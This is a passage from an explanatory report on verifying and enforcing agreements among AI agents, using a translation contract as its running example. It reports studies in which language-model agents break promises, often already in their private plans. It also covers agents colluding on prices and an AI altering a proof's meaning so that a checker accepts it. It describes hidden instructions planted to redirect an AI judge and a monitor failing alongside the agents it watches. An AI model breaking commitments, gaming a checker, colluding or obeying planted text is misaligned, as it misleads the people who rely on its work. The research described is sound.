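Asking a person to confirm every alarm isn't a good solution either. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a human can intervene, and they want to rely more on automatic limits. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine work run without interruption and make the reviewer write a justification when a decision is uncertain or unusual. They also ask how many agents one person can supervise. The answer depends on the task, and they give no number.

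Reviewers need practice as well as time. A credit analyst who hasn't judged an application for years is poorly prepared to overrule an agent. The Santander design therefore includes regular exercises on realistic cases and a minimum amount of practice for anyone who oversees agents.

AI monitors can take over some of the reading, but a monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do. It may also fail at the same time as the agents if something in a shared environment causes many copies of the model to go wrong. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model, ideally from a different family. This helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. A bank can at least keep a map of which agents and monitors share models, data and tools, as de la Chica Rodríguez and his co-authors propose, so that it knows which of them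 a single flaw could affect.

### Who gets to watch

Someone who can watch a whole population of agents, and restrict any of them, has a lot of power over the people those agents work for. The Santander paper acknowledges that a system for detecting discrimination could also be used to spy on workers or customers. To detect a gap in approval rates, the bank must know which group each applicant belongs to, and people may not want it to have that information.

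The bank would have business units run the agents, risk staff question the measurements, and internal auditors check both. That division makes misuse harder to hide, though all three groups work for the same bank. De la Chica Rodríguez and his co-authors concede that an institution could keep all the right records without governing anything, and they ask for independent assessment and the publication of negative results.

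The objection is weak against a buyer that monitors only the job it is paying for, but much stronger against a marketplace that monitors every agent on its platform. The operator could learn what each buyer is willing to pay and what each supplier's costs are. If it also sells translations itself, it could restrict a competitor's agent and present this as a precaution. Still, some organization needs data about the whole market to notice a market-wide rise in prices. It can ask each company for totals instead of full activity records, which reveals less about individual deals, but then it has to trust that the totals are accurate.

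## Checking that the agreed work was done

On delivery day the buyer has 1,000 translated pages and a set of signed progress reports. Before paying the $10,000, it has to verify that the supplier kept its promises, and some promises are much easier to verify than others. Software can confirm in a second that no page is missing, but a bilingual reader might need two weeks to check all the prose, and nobody can establish that the subcontractor didn't keep a copy of its 400 pages.

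### Results that a program can check

Mathematical proofs are the easiest work to check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the steps. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that nobody has to trust the larger software that helps people write proofs, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Anyone can also export a proof and check it again on another machine. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof from agents she knows nothing about.

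In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. Humans occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics they wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem.

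Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, including an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided this issue by taking another route.

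The Fermat agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent picks a statement, and the platform marks it as proved only when Lean accepts the proof. This is almost pure contract-first decomposition, since every piece of work comes with its own check.

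### Checking the right thing

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is therefore a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake might produce a statement that is easy to prove and worthless.

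Anthropic guarded against this with a comparator, a tool documented by Lean that checks a submitted proof against a separately written statement and a list of permitted axioms. The Fermat statement, reproduced in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher 2026), is only a few lines long, while Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November, Xena reported no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional finite simple groups. The strongest evidence that those definitions were right was that the proof had gone through. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a buyer who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

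Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, also point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get it accepted. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a change matters little to someone who asked for a proof of the theorem, because the Lean version proves it, but it matters more to someone who asked for a check of the written argument.

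Proof checkers can have bugs, so it helps to run a second, independent one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a flaw in Lean that Lean's developers have since patched. A proof that a program is correct also may not cover the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program that had a proof of correctness but still hit a memory error in the underlying Lean software.

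The statement problem also arises in translation. Suppose the buyer's software checks that every number in the original also appears in the translation. It will wrongly reject a German page that correctly turns "3.5 mg" into "3,5 mg", and it will pass a page where two doses are swapped. Someone has to think through what the check should test before relying on its result.

### Checking a random sample

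For errors that only a reader can find, the buyer can check a random sample of the pages. If 5% of the pages are bad, a sample of 50 will contain at least one bad page with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. At $2 a page, checking the sample costs $100, while reading everything would cost $2,000.

| Bad pages among 1,000 | Chance that 50 random pages include one |
|---|---|
| 400 | Almost 100% |
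| 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 1 | 5% |

If a buyer checks 50 pages at random and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of all the pages are bad, because if 6% were bad, the sample would include at least one bad page more than 95% of the time. But the sample could easily miss a single serious error, such as a wrong dose, so a sensible buyer would read every safety page and sample the rest.

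The reader also has to recognise a bad page. If they notice only four out of five, the chance of detection falls from 92% to 87%. The choice of pages matters more. If the supplier can guess which pages the buyer will read, it can assign its best translator to those, so the buyer should draw the sample after delivery. The buyer should also use what it knows about who did the work. If all 50 bad pages are among the subcontractor's 400, then 20 checks of those pages are as likely to find one as 50 checks across the whole job.

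### Checking which computation ran

Suppose a translation contract requires a particular large language model, but the supplier could save money by using a smaller one. The translation may look fine either way. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists several such deviations that a customer can't see, including using a cheaper, less precise version of the model and cutting an answer short. Three techniques can establish that a stated program ran on stated data, but none of them shows that the translation is good.

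Refereed delegation uses two providers who check each other. In the version by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, it works like this:

1. Two providers run the same job. Each sends the referee a hash of its result, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
2. If the hashes match, the buyer accepts the result.
3. If they differ, each provider sends hashes of its intermediate states. The referee finds the last state on which the two agree and asks for more closely spaced hashes after that point. With ten intervals per round, three rounds find one step among 1,000.
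4. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation for which both providers report the same inputs but different outputs.
5. The referee recomputes only that operation and sees which provider was wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the buyer can act as referee. But the method works only if honest providers get exactly the same result, and ordinarily they may not. Computers round decimals as they add, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. On Nvidia's A100 chips, it added 58% to the time needed to run a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 98% for a model with eight billion. Two providers together would therefore use between three and four times the computing time of one ordinary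 run. The tests used single chips and models that are small by today's standards.

This check works only if at least one provider is honest. If both use the same cheap model and report the same output, no dispute arises and the buyer doesn't detect the cheating. Two providers that rent from the same data centre could also suffer the same fault.

A cryptographic proof needs only one provider. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how it works. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (its learned parameters). It then expresses the computation as many equations that all hold only if every intermediate value is right. Random challenges reduce the work of checking them. For instance, 20 rounds of challenges reduce a claim about a sum of a million terms to a claim about a single value, and a provider that cheated anywhere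 would almost certainly be caught. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker also learns nothing about the weights or other private data.

These proofs have become much cheaper. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation. Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation on open models with about 30 billion parameters, and a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If such a request covers four pages and their translation, proofs for all 1,000 pages would cost about $16. Proofs of training are still slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system in which proving one fine-tuning step, a small adjustment to an existing model, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

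Each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, so the system isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a private model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token of the output. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model a little. Sable's version of one model picks the same next token as the original in 86% of positions.

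A faster approach samples the computation itself. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas an older full proof of the same seven-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The assurance is weaker because most of the computation goes unchecked.

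In a trusted execution environment, the chip isolates a program from the owner of the machine and signs a statement of which program is running. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the buyer check this statement before sending any confidential pages. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput from this protection on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with untuned standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, so their best case may be optimistic for an ordinary user.

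The buyer then has to trust the chip's maker and design. That seems reasonable for a translation contract, where the manufacturer has no stake in the result. A cryptographic proof is worth the extra money if the parties distrust the hardware or strangers need to check the result years later. Refereed delegation makes the most sense for long computations such as training, where proofs are still expensive.

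### Judging work that has no correct answer

No proof can show that a translated novel has a consistent voice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party judge such work, such as a human expert, an auditing agent or a panel. They warn that judges can disagree even when following precise rules.

AI agents can make useful reviewers. The Fermat agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Asher had one agent compare parts of that proof with the published papers and a second agent challenge the first one's report, which led to corrections. But Lean rejected any faulty proof that the Fermat reviewers missed, and no comparable check exists for a novel.

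A judge's error rate on one kind of text does little to predict its error rate on another, so the buyer should measure it on pages like its own. The buyer can plant 40 mistakes in a copy of the translation and count how many the judge finds. If the judge finds 30, it misses about a quarter of such mistakes. The buyer should also count how many good passages the judge rejects, since those errors harm the supplier.

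Comparing the mistakes that two judges find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one judge finds 20 mistakes, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second judge found half of the mistakes on the first judge's list. If it also found half of all the mistakes, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the judges err independently. If they have the same blind spots, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. This is a serious problem for AI judges because different models often make the same mistakes.

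Tomašev and colleagues also mention a game in which several agents give a verdict and those in the majority share a reward. Each agent therefore has an incentive to predict what the others will say. An agent that spots a subtle mistranslation but expects the others to praise the fluent prose is more likely to be rewarded if it praises the prose too. The supplier could also hide instructions to an AI judge in the pages, so the judge should treat everything in them as text to assess, not as instructions to follow.

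The parties can avoid some of this by agreeing on who decides. Whether a translation captures the author's voice is a matter of taste, so the contract can instead require a named editor's signed approval. The supplier then bears the risk that the editor is unreasonable, and would be wise to get a sample chapter approved first.

### When the facts are outside the computer

Suppose the contract also includes 500 printed manuals. A smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically, usually on a blockchain, could hold the buyer's money in escrow and pay the supplier when the manuals arrive. But the program cannot observe the warehouse, so it has to rely on data sent by an outside source, called an oracle. The program can check who sent a message but not whether the message is true, which is known as the oracle problem.

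A smart contract might pay a supplier for a delivery even though nobody has opened the box, which could be full of blank paper. The driver scans a barcode at the warehouse, the carrier's system signs a "delivered" message, and the contract releases the payment. A tracking device doesn't solve this, because somebody can attach it to a different box. Requiring two of three witnesses to confirm the delivery is better than relying on one, but the supplier could bribe two of them with $2,000 each and still keep $6,000 of an unearned $10,000 payment.

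Digital delivery is easier to check but has the same problem. A program can confirm that a file with a particular hash has arrived, which works well for a file that already exists, such as a stock photograph. A translation doesn't exist when the parties sign, so they can't put its hash in the contract. Tomašev and colleagues have the program release the money when it receives a signed approval from the delegator or an authorised third party. That makes a person or an agent the oracle, and a delegator could withhold approval to avoid paying. Their remedy is a deposit and a period for raising disputes, which deal with what happens after a breach.

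### How verification passes up a chain

Signed reports can pass up the chain on delivery, much as they do during the work. Tomašev and colleagues add a receipt that states the task, the date and the standard. The supplier signs it when accepting the subcontractor's 400 pages. As with progress reports, the buyer may end up checking only the signatures.

The Fermat project shows how much better a chain can work when agents pass along their evidence as well as their verdicts. Its final theorem rests on 29,511 others, which agents proved separately. All the proofs are available, so anyone can run the checker on them instead of trusting an agent's word.

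A buyer can similarly ask the supplier to state which pages the subcontractor translated and to deliver them with the originals, so that the buyer can draw its own sample from those pages.

Cryptographic proofs may eventually let a chain hand over evidence without the underlying data. One proof can certify that a program correctly checked another proof, so a long series of checks could end in a single short proof. Solberg has built only parts of this for Sable, whose proof for a 4,096-token request is still 135 megabytes.

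### Revealing only whether a party complied

Some evidence is too sensitive to share with the buyer. The supplier may have promised never to paste the buyer's pages into a public translation website. Its activity logs would help the buyer check whether it kept this promise, but they also contain other clients' documents and the supplier's own working methods.

The parties could hire an intermediary to inspect on their behalf, as arms inspectors do for states. They first agree on a question, such as "Did any of these 1,000 pages go to an outside service?" The intermediary, an AI auditor, reads the supplier's logs and can ask for records that seem to be missing. It gives both parties the same short report, which answers the question and rates how complete the evidence was, and then it deletes the logs. If the auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, the supplier can confirm which program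 will read its data before handing it over.

The questions need limits, because even yes-or-no answers reveal information. A buyer that is allowed to ask whether the supplier's costs are below $6 a page, then below $5, will soon work out the actual figure. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one figure among a million. The parties should agree on the wording and number of questions in advance.

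The auditor sees only what the supplier provides, which is a harder problem. A supplier can edit its logs before handing them over or fabricate them entirely, and an employee could have used a private phone that left no trace in the company's systems. Trusted hardware protects the logs from the auditor's operator, but it can't show that they are complete. For now, confidential auditing suits cases where the auditor can compare the records with an independent source, such as bank statements. It isn't reliable enough when the stakes are very high and someone is determined to cheat.

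### Which agreements are worth checking

For the translation job, using the prices above, the buyer faces roughly these costs:

| Promise | Way to check it | Cost for 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| All pages and numbers are present | Software | Almost nothing |
| The agreed open model did the translation | Cryptographic proof | About $16 |
| Fewer than about 6% of pages are bad | 50 random checks, none bad | $100 |
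| Every page is accurate | A reader checks them all | $2,000, and the reader can still miss errors |
| The style suits the book | A named editor decides | The editor's fee |
| Nobody kept a copy | None | Not available at any price |

Random checks save the most money on large, uniform jobs. The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad pages and hardly at all on the total number of pages, so 50 checks are about as informative for 100,000 pages as for 1,000. If those checks cost $100, they add 1% to a $10,000 contract and 0.01% to a $1 million one. Sampling saves nothing on a ten-page leaflet, because a useful sample would have to include every page.

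Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents competing on price will skip expensive checks, and that people with less money will end up with unverified work. They want checks to be mandatory for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. The case for this is strongest where a failure hurts someone outside the contract, such as a patient who reads a wrong dose and had no say in whether the buyer spent $100 or $2,000 on checking.

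Promises not to do something are the hardest to verify. A log can show that a subcontractor's agent deleted a file, but not that no other copy exists. The buyer can sometimes change the job so that it no longer depends on the promise. If the agent works on the buyer's own server and cannot export files, the buyer has much less need for a promise not to keep copies, although a person could still photograph the screen.

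## What happens when an agent breaks an agreement

Finding bad pages changes little unless somebody then loses money, work or reputation. A commitment device sets such a loss in advance for breaking a promise, or makes the promise impossible to break. Chan and colleagues give escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts as examples. In an assurance contract, people pledge money to a project but pay only if enough others pledge too.

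The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows why agents need such devices. Suppose the agents of two translation agencies promise to have a chapter proofread for each other. The work costs an agency $100 in staff time and is worth $200 to the other. Each has to decide before it sees what the other has done. Its net gain is:

| | The other keeps its promise | The other breaks it |
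|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | $200 − $100 = $100 | −$100 |
| **Break** | $200 | $0 |

Like the two team members who both shirked, each agency does better by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. Here each gains $100 by doing so, so both break their promises and end up with nothing.

Now add an enforceable contract. If only one agency breaks its promise, it must pay the other $150.

| | The other keeps its promise | The other breaks it |
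|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | $100 | −$100 + $150 = $50 |
| **Break** | $200 − $150 = $50 | $0 |

Keeping the promise now pays $50 more in both cases. Any transfer above $100 would have this effect, and if it leads both agencies to keep their promises, neither has to pay. But the example assumes that somebody always finds out who broke the promise and can collect the money.

### How large a penalty has to be

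Suppose the subcontractor promised that a person would revise all 400 pages after a machine had translated them. Skipping the revision saves $1,500, and there is a 30% chance that anyone detects it. If the subcontractor loses its $3,000 payment when caught, its expected loss is only $900, so cheating pays. A stake, money that it deposits beforehand and forfeits if found in breach, can change that. Cheating doesn't pay when

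*d* × (*P* + *S*) > *G*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *P* the payment lost, *S* the stake and *G* the gain from cheating. Here 0.3 × ($3,000 + *S*) must exceed $1,500, so the stake must exceed $2,000.

| Chance of detection | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $12,000 |
| 20% | $4,500 |
| 30% | $2,000 |
| 40% | $750 |
| 50% | $0 |

Better checking can therefore replace a large deposit. At a detection rate of 10%, the subcontractor would have to risk four times its fee.

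If mistaken findings also cause 5% of honest subcontractors to lose their payment and stake, cheating raises the risk of that loss by only 25 percentage points, from 5% to 30%. The stake then has to exceed $3,000 to deter cheating. An honest subcontractor would expect to lose about $300 per job, a tenth of its fee, and might raise its price or decline the work.

The payment also has to be recoverable. If the supplier has paid half of the $3,000 in advance and can't get it back, the required stake rises from $2,000 to $3,500.

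### Escrow and optimistic settlement

Escrow keeps the payment out of both parties' hands until the work is done. A bank or another third party can hold it, or a smart contract can. Tomašev and colleagues combine escrow with a stake and an "optimistic" rule, under which work counts as accepted unless someone challenges it in time. For the subcontract, it might work like this:

1. The supplier deposits the $3,000 payment and the subcontractor deposits a $2,500 stake.
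2. The subcontractor delivers the pages, which starts a dispute period of five days.
3. If the supplier raises no challenge, the program sends the subcontractor all $5,500.
4. To challenge the work, the supplier must post a bond of $2,500, matching the stake.
5. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

Most jobs should end at the third step, without the cost of a panel. The bond discourages the supplier from inventing complaints to avoid paying. If winning only returns the supplier's $3,000 and losing costs it $2,500, a challenge is worthwhile when the chance of winning exceeds about 45%. Some real breaches therefore go unchallenged because they are hard to prove.

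The rule depends on someone checking the work. If the supplier examines 60% of jobs in time and recognises a skipped revision in half of those, the chance of detection is 30%. If it examines only 20%, the chance falls to 10% and a $2,500 stake is far too small. For errors that surface after the dispute period, Tomašev and colleagues would lower the agent's reputation score, but the money can no longer be recovered.

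The contract can also cover work that is never delivered. It might name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first misses a checkpoint, or it might have the task auctioned again and charge the defaulting agent the difference. A subcontractor that abandons a $3,000 job would then owe $500 if its replacement costs $3,500. Tomašev and colleagues add waiting periods and rising fees so that a task isn't passed endlessly between barely qualified agents.

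Smart contracts can be vulnerable to "reentrancy" attacks, in which a thief makes an escrow program pay again before it has recorded the first payment. A commitment device also fails if its owner can evade it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user can escape a promise built into an agent's model by shutting the agent down. They also warn that better cooperation among agents can hurt outsiders. For example, suppliers' agents could post stakes to enforce a secret agreement on prices.

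### Parties who can't afford a stake

A freelance translator with $500 in the bank can't deposit $2,000, however honest she is. The optimistic rule creates the same problem for customers, who can't challenge bad work unless they can raise the bond. A market that relies on stakes alone would therefore select for wealth as well as reliability, which is a serious objection to it.

Smaller batches reduce the stake required. Suppose the supplier divides the 400 pages into four batches and checks each before releasing the next. The translator earns $750 per batch and saves $375 by skipping the revision. If the chance of detection is still 30%, the stake only has to exceed $500, and the translator can reuse the same deposit for each batch. But the supplier has to check more often, and the job takes longer.

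A guarantor could also post the stake for a fee. The translator would then have less to lose from cheating, so the guarantor would need to watch her work or demand repayment after a breach. Tomašev and colleagues propose a minimum level of reliability for every user, whatever they can pay, but don't settle who would pay for it.

### Reputation as a stake

A good record can serve as a deposit that needs no cash. Suppose the subcontractor's reputation brings it an extra $200 of profit on each of its next 20 jobs. That adds $4,000 to what it could lose, for a total of $7,000. Thirty percent of that is $2,100, more than the $1,500 it could gain by cheating. An agent that plans to leave the market after this job doesn't have this incentive to keep the agreement.

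Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of what an agent has done, from trust, a delegator's own judgement about a particular task. The simplest reputation system logs every job on a ledger that nobody can alter. Permanent records can still mislead:

- An agent can collect hundreds of successes on easy jobs. A perfect record on one-page leaflets reveals little about its ability to translate a contract.
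- A competitor can commission a real job and falsely report that it failed.
- An agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

Reputation is a weaker deterrent if the subcontractor can start again under a new name. If it can register another company for $300 and rebuild its record with $700 worth of easy jobs, losing its reputation costs it only $1,000. The expected loss from cheating then falls to $1,200, which makes cheating profitable again.

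Signed credentials for particular skills, such as legal translation, make easy jobs less useful for building a reputation. Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents with little trust lower spending limits and more supervision. These restrictions make it harder for cheats to start over, but they also burden honest newcomers. They therefore work best alongside identity binding, which lets a marketplace apply a company's bad record to its new agents.

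### Who decides a dispute

In arbitration, the parties agree beforehand to accept a private judge's decision. Human arbitrators are too expensive for small deals. If one in 20 leaflet translations leads to a dispute, and a human arbitrator costs $400 per dispute, arbitration adds an average of $20 to the cost of each translation. An AI arbitrator that could settle each dispute for $10 would add only 50 cents. Cheap arbitration could make many small agreements enforceable for the first time.

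An AI arbitrator could read the contract before the work starts and ask both sides to confirm its interpretation. In a dispute, it would collect messages and activity logs, hear both sides and explain its decision, and the escrow program would then pay out. The loser could pay a small fee for a second automated review or a larger one for a human review. Current models can do much of this when the evidence is in documents. They are less dependable when the two sides submit conflicting evidence about physical events, and nobody can yet show that an AI judge is neutral enough to decide disputes over very large sums.

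AI arbitration services have started with narrow cases. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes an AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association and its international centre that handles only two-party construction disputes in which all the evidence is documents. Courts may still reject such decisions. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian ruling that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI.

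Any arbitrator first has to know what the parties agreed. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger maintain, helps when two agents have kept different records of a deal. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026), the buyer's agent fetches the terms before it commits and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint that the seller has quoted. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recompute the fingerprint from its copy, and a match shows that nobody has changed the terms. The parties can also choose which country's law applies and how they will settle disputes.

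The AAA says that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". The protocol could prove that the contract required human revision, but the arbitrator would still have to decide whether the subcontractor did the revision. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed procedure for disputes between agents, also distinguishes a valid cryptographic proof from satisfactory performance of the contract.

*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes that agents trade licences for data and creative work as blockchain tokens, with fields for the governing law and the method of resolving disputes. Muttoni and Zhao, who work for a blockchain foundation, believe that this would create legal personhood for agents. A field in a licence can't make software a legal person, though it can help a court identify the rules that two companies chose.

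### When the code did not foresee the case

No contract lists everything that can go wrong. Suppose the buyer's file server fails for two days, and the subcontractor can't open its pages and misses the deadline. The smart contract confiscates the stake, as its terms require. The parties could have added an exception for server failures, but it wouldn't cover a translator falling ill or a source file that contains the wrong edition of the manual.

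This is a good argument against letting code make the final decision. It is a weaker argument against escrow, because a program can hold the money while someone with more discretion decides. The parties might let software handle clear cases, such as full delivery with no complaint, and send the rest to an arbitrator. There is evidently some demand for this, since the American Arbitration Association set up a panel for such cases in July 2026 (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). A program that can wait for a human ruling gives up some speed and certainty, which were the main reasons for using code.

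### Undoing what an agent did

Sometimes the best remedy is to reverse the action. If a buyer's agent misreads its instructions and orders 10,000 pages, the buyer wants to cancel the order, and compensation from its own software would be of little use. Chan and colleagues use the term "rollbacks" for systems that reverse agents' actions. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and developers have built software that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier state. If malicious text spreads from agent to agent, whoever runs the channel could withdraw the messages before more agents read them.

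Parties can also agree on a rollback in advance. Two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. This would lower the risk of dealing with a stranger's agent.

A rollback can return a payment but not a translator's week of work. Rollbacks also move risk to the other party, because a supplier can't plan its staffing if customers may cancel at any time. If rollbacks are easy, owners may become careless, since others bear the losses from their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with premiums and deductibles, so that an owner who relies on rollbacks bears part of the cost.

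### Do language-model agents keep their promises?

AI agents often break promises when there is no penalty for doing so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. In one, players share a lake that collapses if they catch too many fish. The researchers assigned each model a public promise, such as how many fish it would catch, showed it the other players' promises and then let it choose its action in private. Averaged across models, games and group sizes, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios.

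Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. Most of the models usually showed little sign in their written reasoning of having noticed that they were breaking a promise. But the models hadn't chosen these promises, and the game made clear that the promises weren't binding, so the figures are a poor guide to behaviour under a signed contract.

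A second experiment removed the first of these weaknesses. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let groups of five agents make their own promises over ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. The results depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken promises | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
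| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. But frequent breaches did not always mean selfishness. In a game where diners split the bill equally, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly every promise. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal, which left everyone worse off. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, which benefited everyone.

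Agents sometimes broke fewer promises with experience. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the dining game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as mere talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A marketplace that admits different models should therefore specify which messages are binding, which A2A does not do.

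Agents can also be wrong about whether a promise still stands. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even someone with no right to release them, while smaller models kept promises after the person they had promised released them. An explicit rule about who may cancel a promise corrected the larger models' error, and an agent could apply it by recording what it owes to whom. An agent may also make a promise without taking any step that would make it possible to keep, such as setting a reminder. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests for this. A stake would penalise such an agent's owner, but a reminder would be a simpler fix.

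### What contracts and mediators add

Researchers tried contracts on simpler agents before language models became common. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. When such programs learn separately in one-off dilemmas like the proofreading example, they tend to end up defecting, or refusing to cooperate. Haupt and colleagues (2024) gave learning agents formal contracts that moved rewards between them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoopEval* that some versions rule out every stable outcome except those best for the group as a whole, but can divide the gains very unequally. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed that both sides need to accept the contract, because payments that each player promises unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

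Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms using six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. The models played four dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. Under the contract rule, each player proposed payments tied to particular actions, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. Under the mediator rule, players could let a program, the mediator, choose for them according to a published plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. Under that plan, nobody can exploit a player who uses the mediator.

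The table shows the points players earned, on a scale from 0% (everyone defected) to 100% (everyone cooperated). The last column shows results from a simulated population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Device | Share of the possible gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners | 23% | Not tested |
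| Reputation, with the player's own history only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation worked badly, even though in theory it can sustain full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Marketplace operators therefore can't assume that publishing agents' records will make other agents reward good conduct.

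Contracts worked best on average, but the agents did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. These results probably overstate how well contracts work, because the software in these games detected every action and made every payment, whereas the supplier has only a 30% chance of noticing the skipped revision.

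### Fining an agent that owns nothing

Fining an AI agent that has no money and may not exist next week seems unlikely to work. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how reliably language models respond to threats of legal action or social disapproval. The contract experiment shows that models can respond to penalties when they are told to maximise points and the penalties reduce their points. It doesn't show that they would care about penalties without that instruction.

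In the translation job, the stake belongs to the subcontractor, a company that wants its money back. If that company decides whether to order the revision, a stake above $2,000 makes skipping it unprofitable.

A penalty just large enough to deter a company from deliberate cheating can be much too small to make it control an unreliable agent. Suppose an agent skips the revision on its own initiative on one job in ten, and the company could prevent this by spending $100 per job on supervision. With a $2,500 stake, each skipped revision saves the company $1,500 and costs it an expected $1,650, so prevention would save it only $15 per job on average, far less than the $100 it would spend. The stake would have to exceed about $5,300 before supervision paid for itself.

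## Shared rules and institutions for populations of agents

Stakes, escrow and arbitration protect the parties to an agreement from each other, but they don't protect anyone outside it. Suppose two suppliers dominate legal translation on a marketplace, and their agents settle on $10 a page when competition would bring the price down to $8. Both agents stick to the arrangement, and the suppliers earn more at the buyers' expense.

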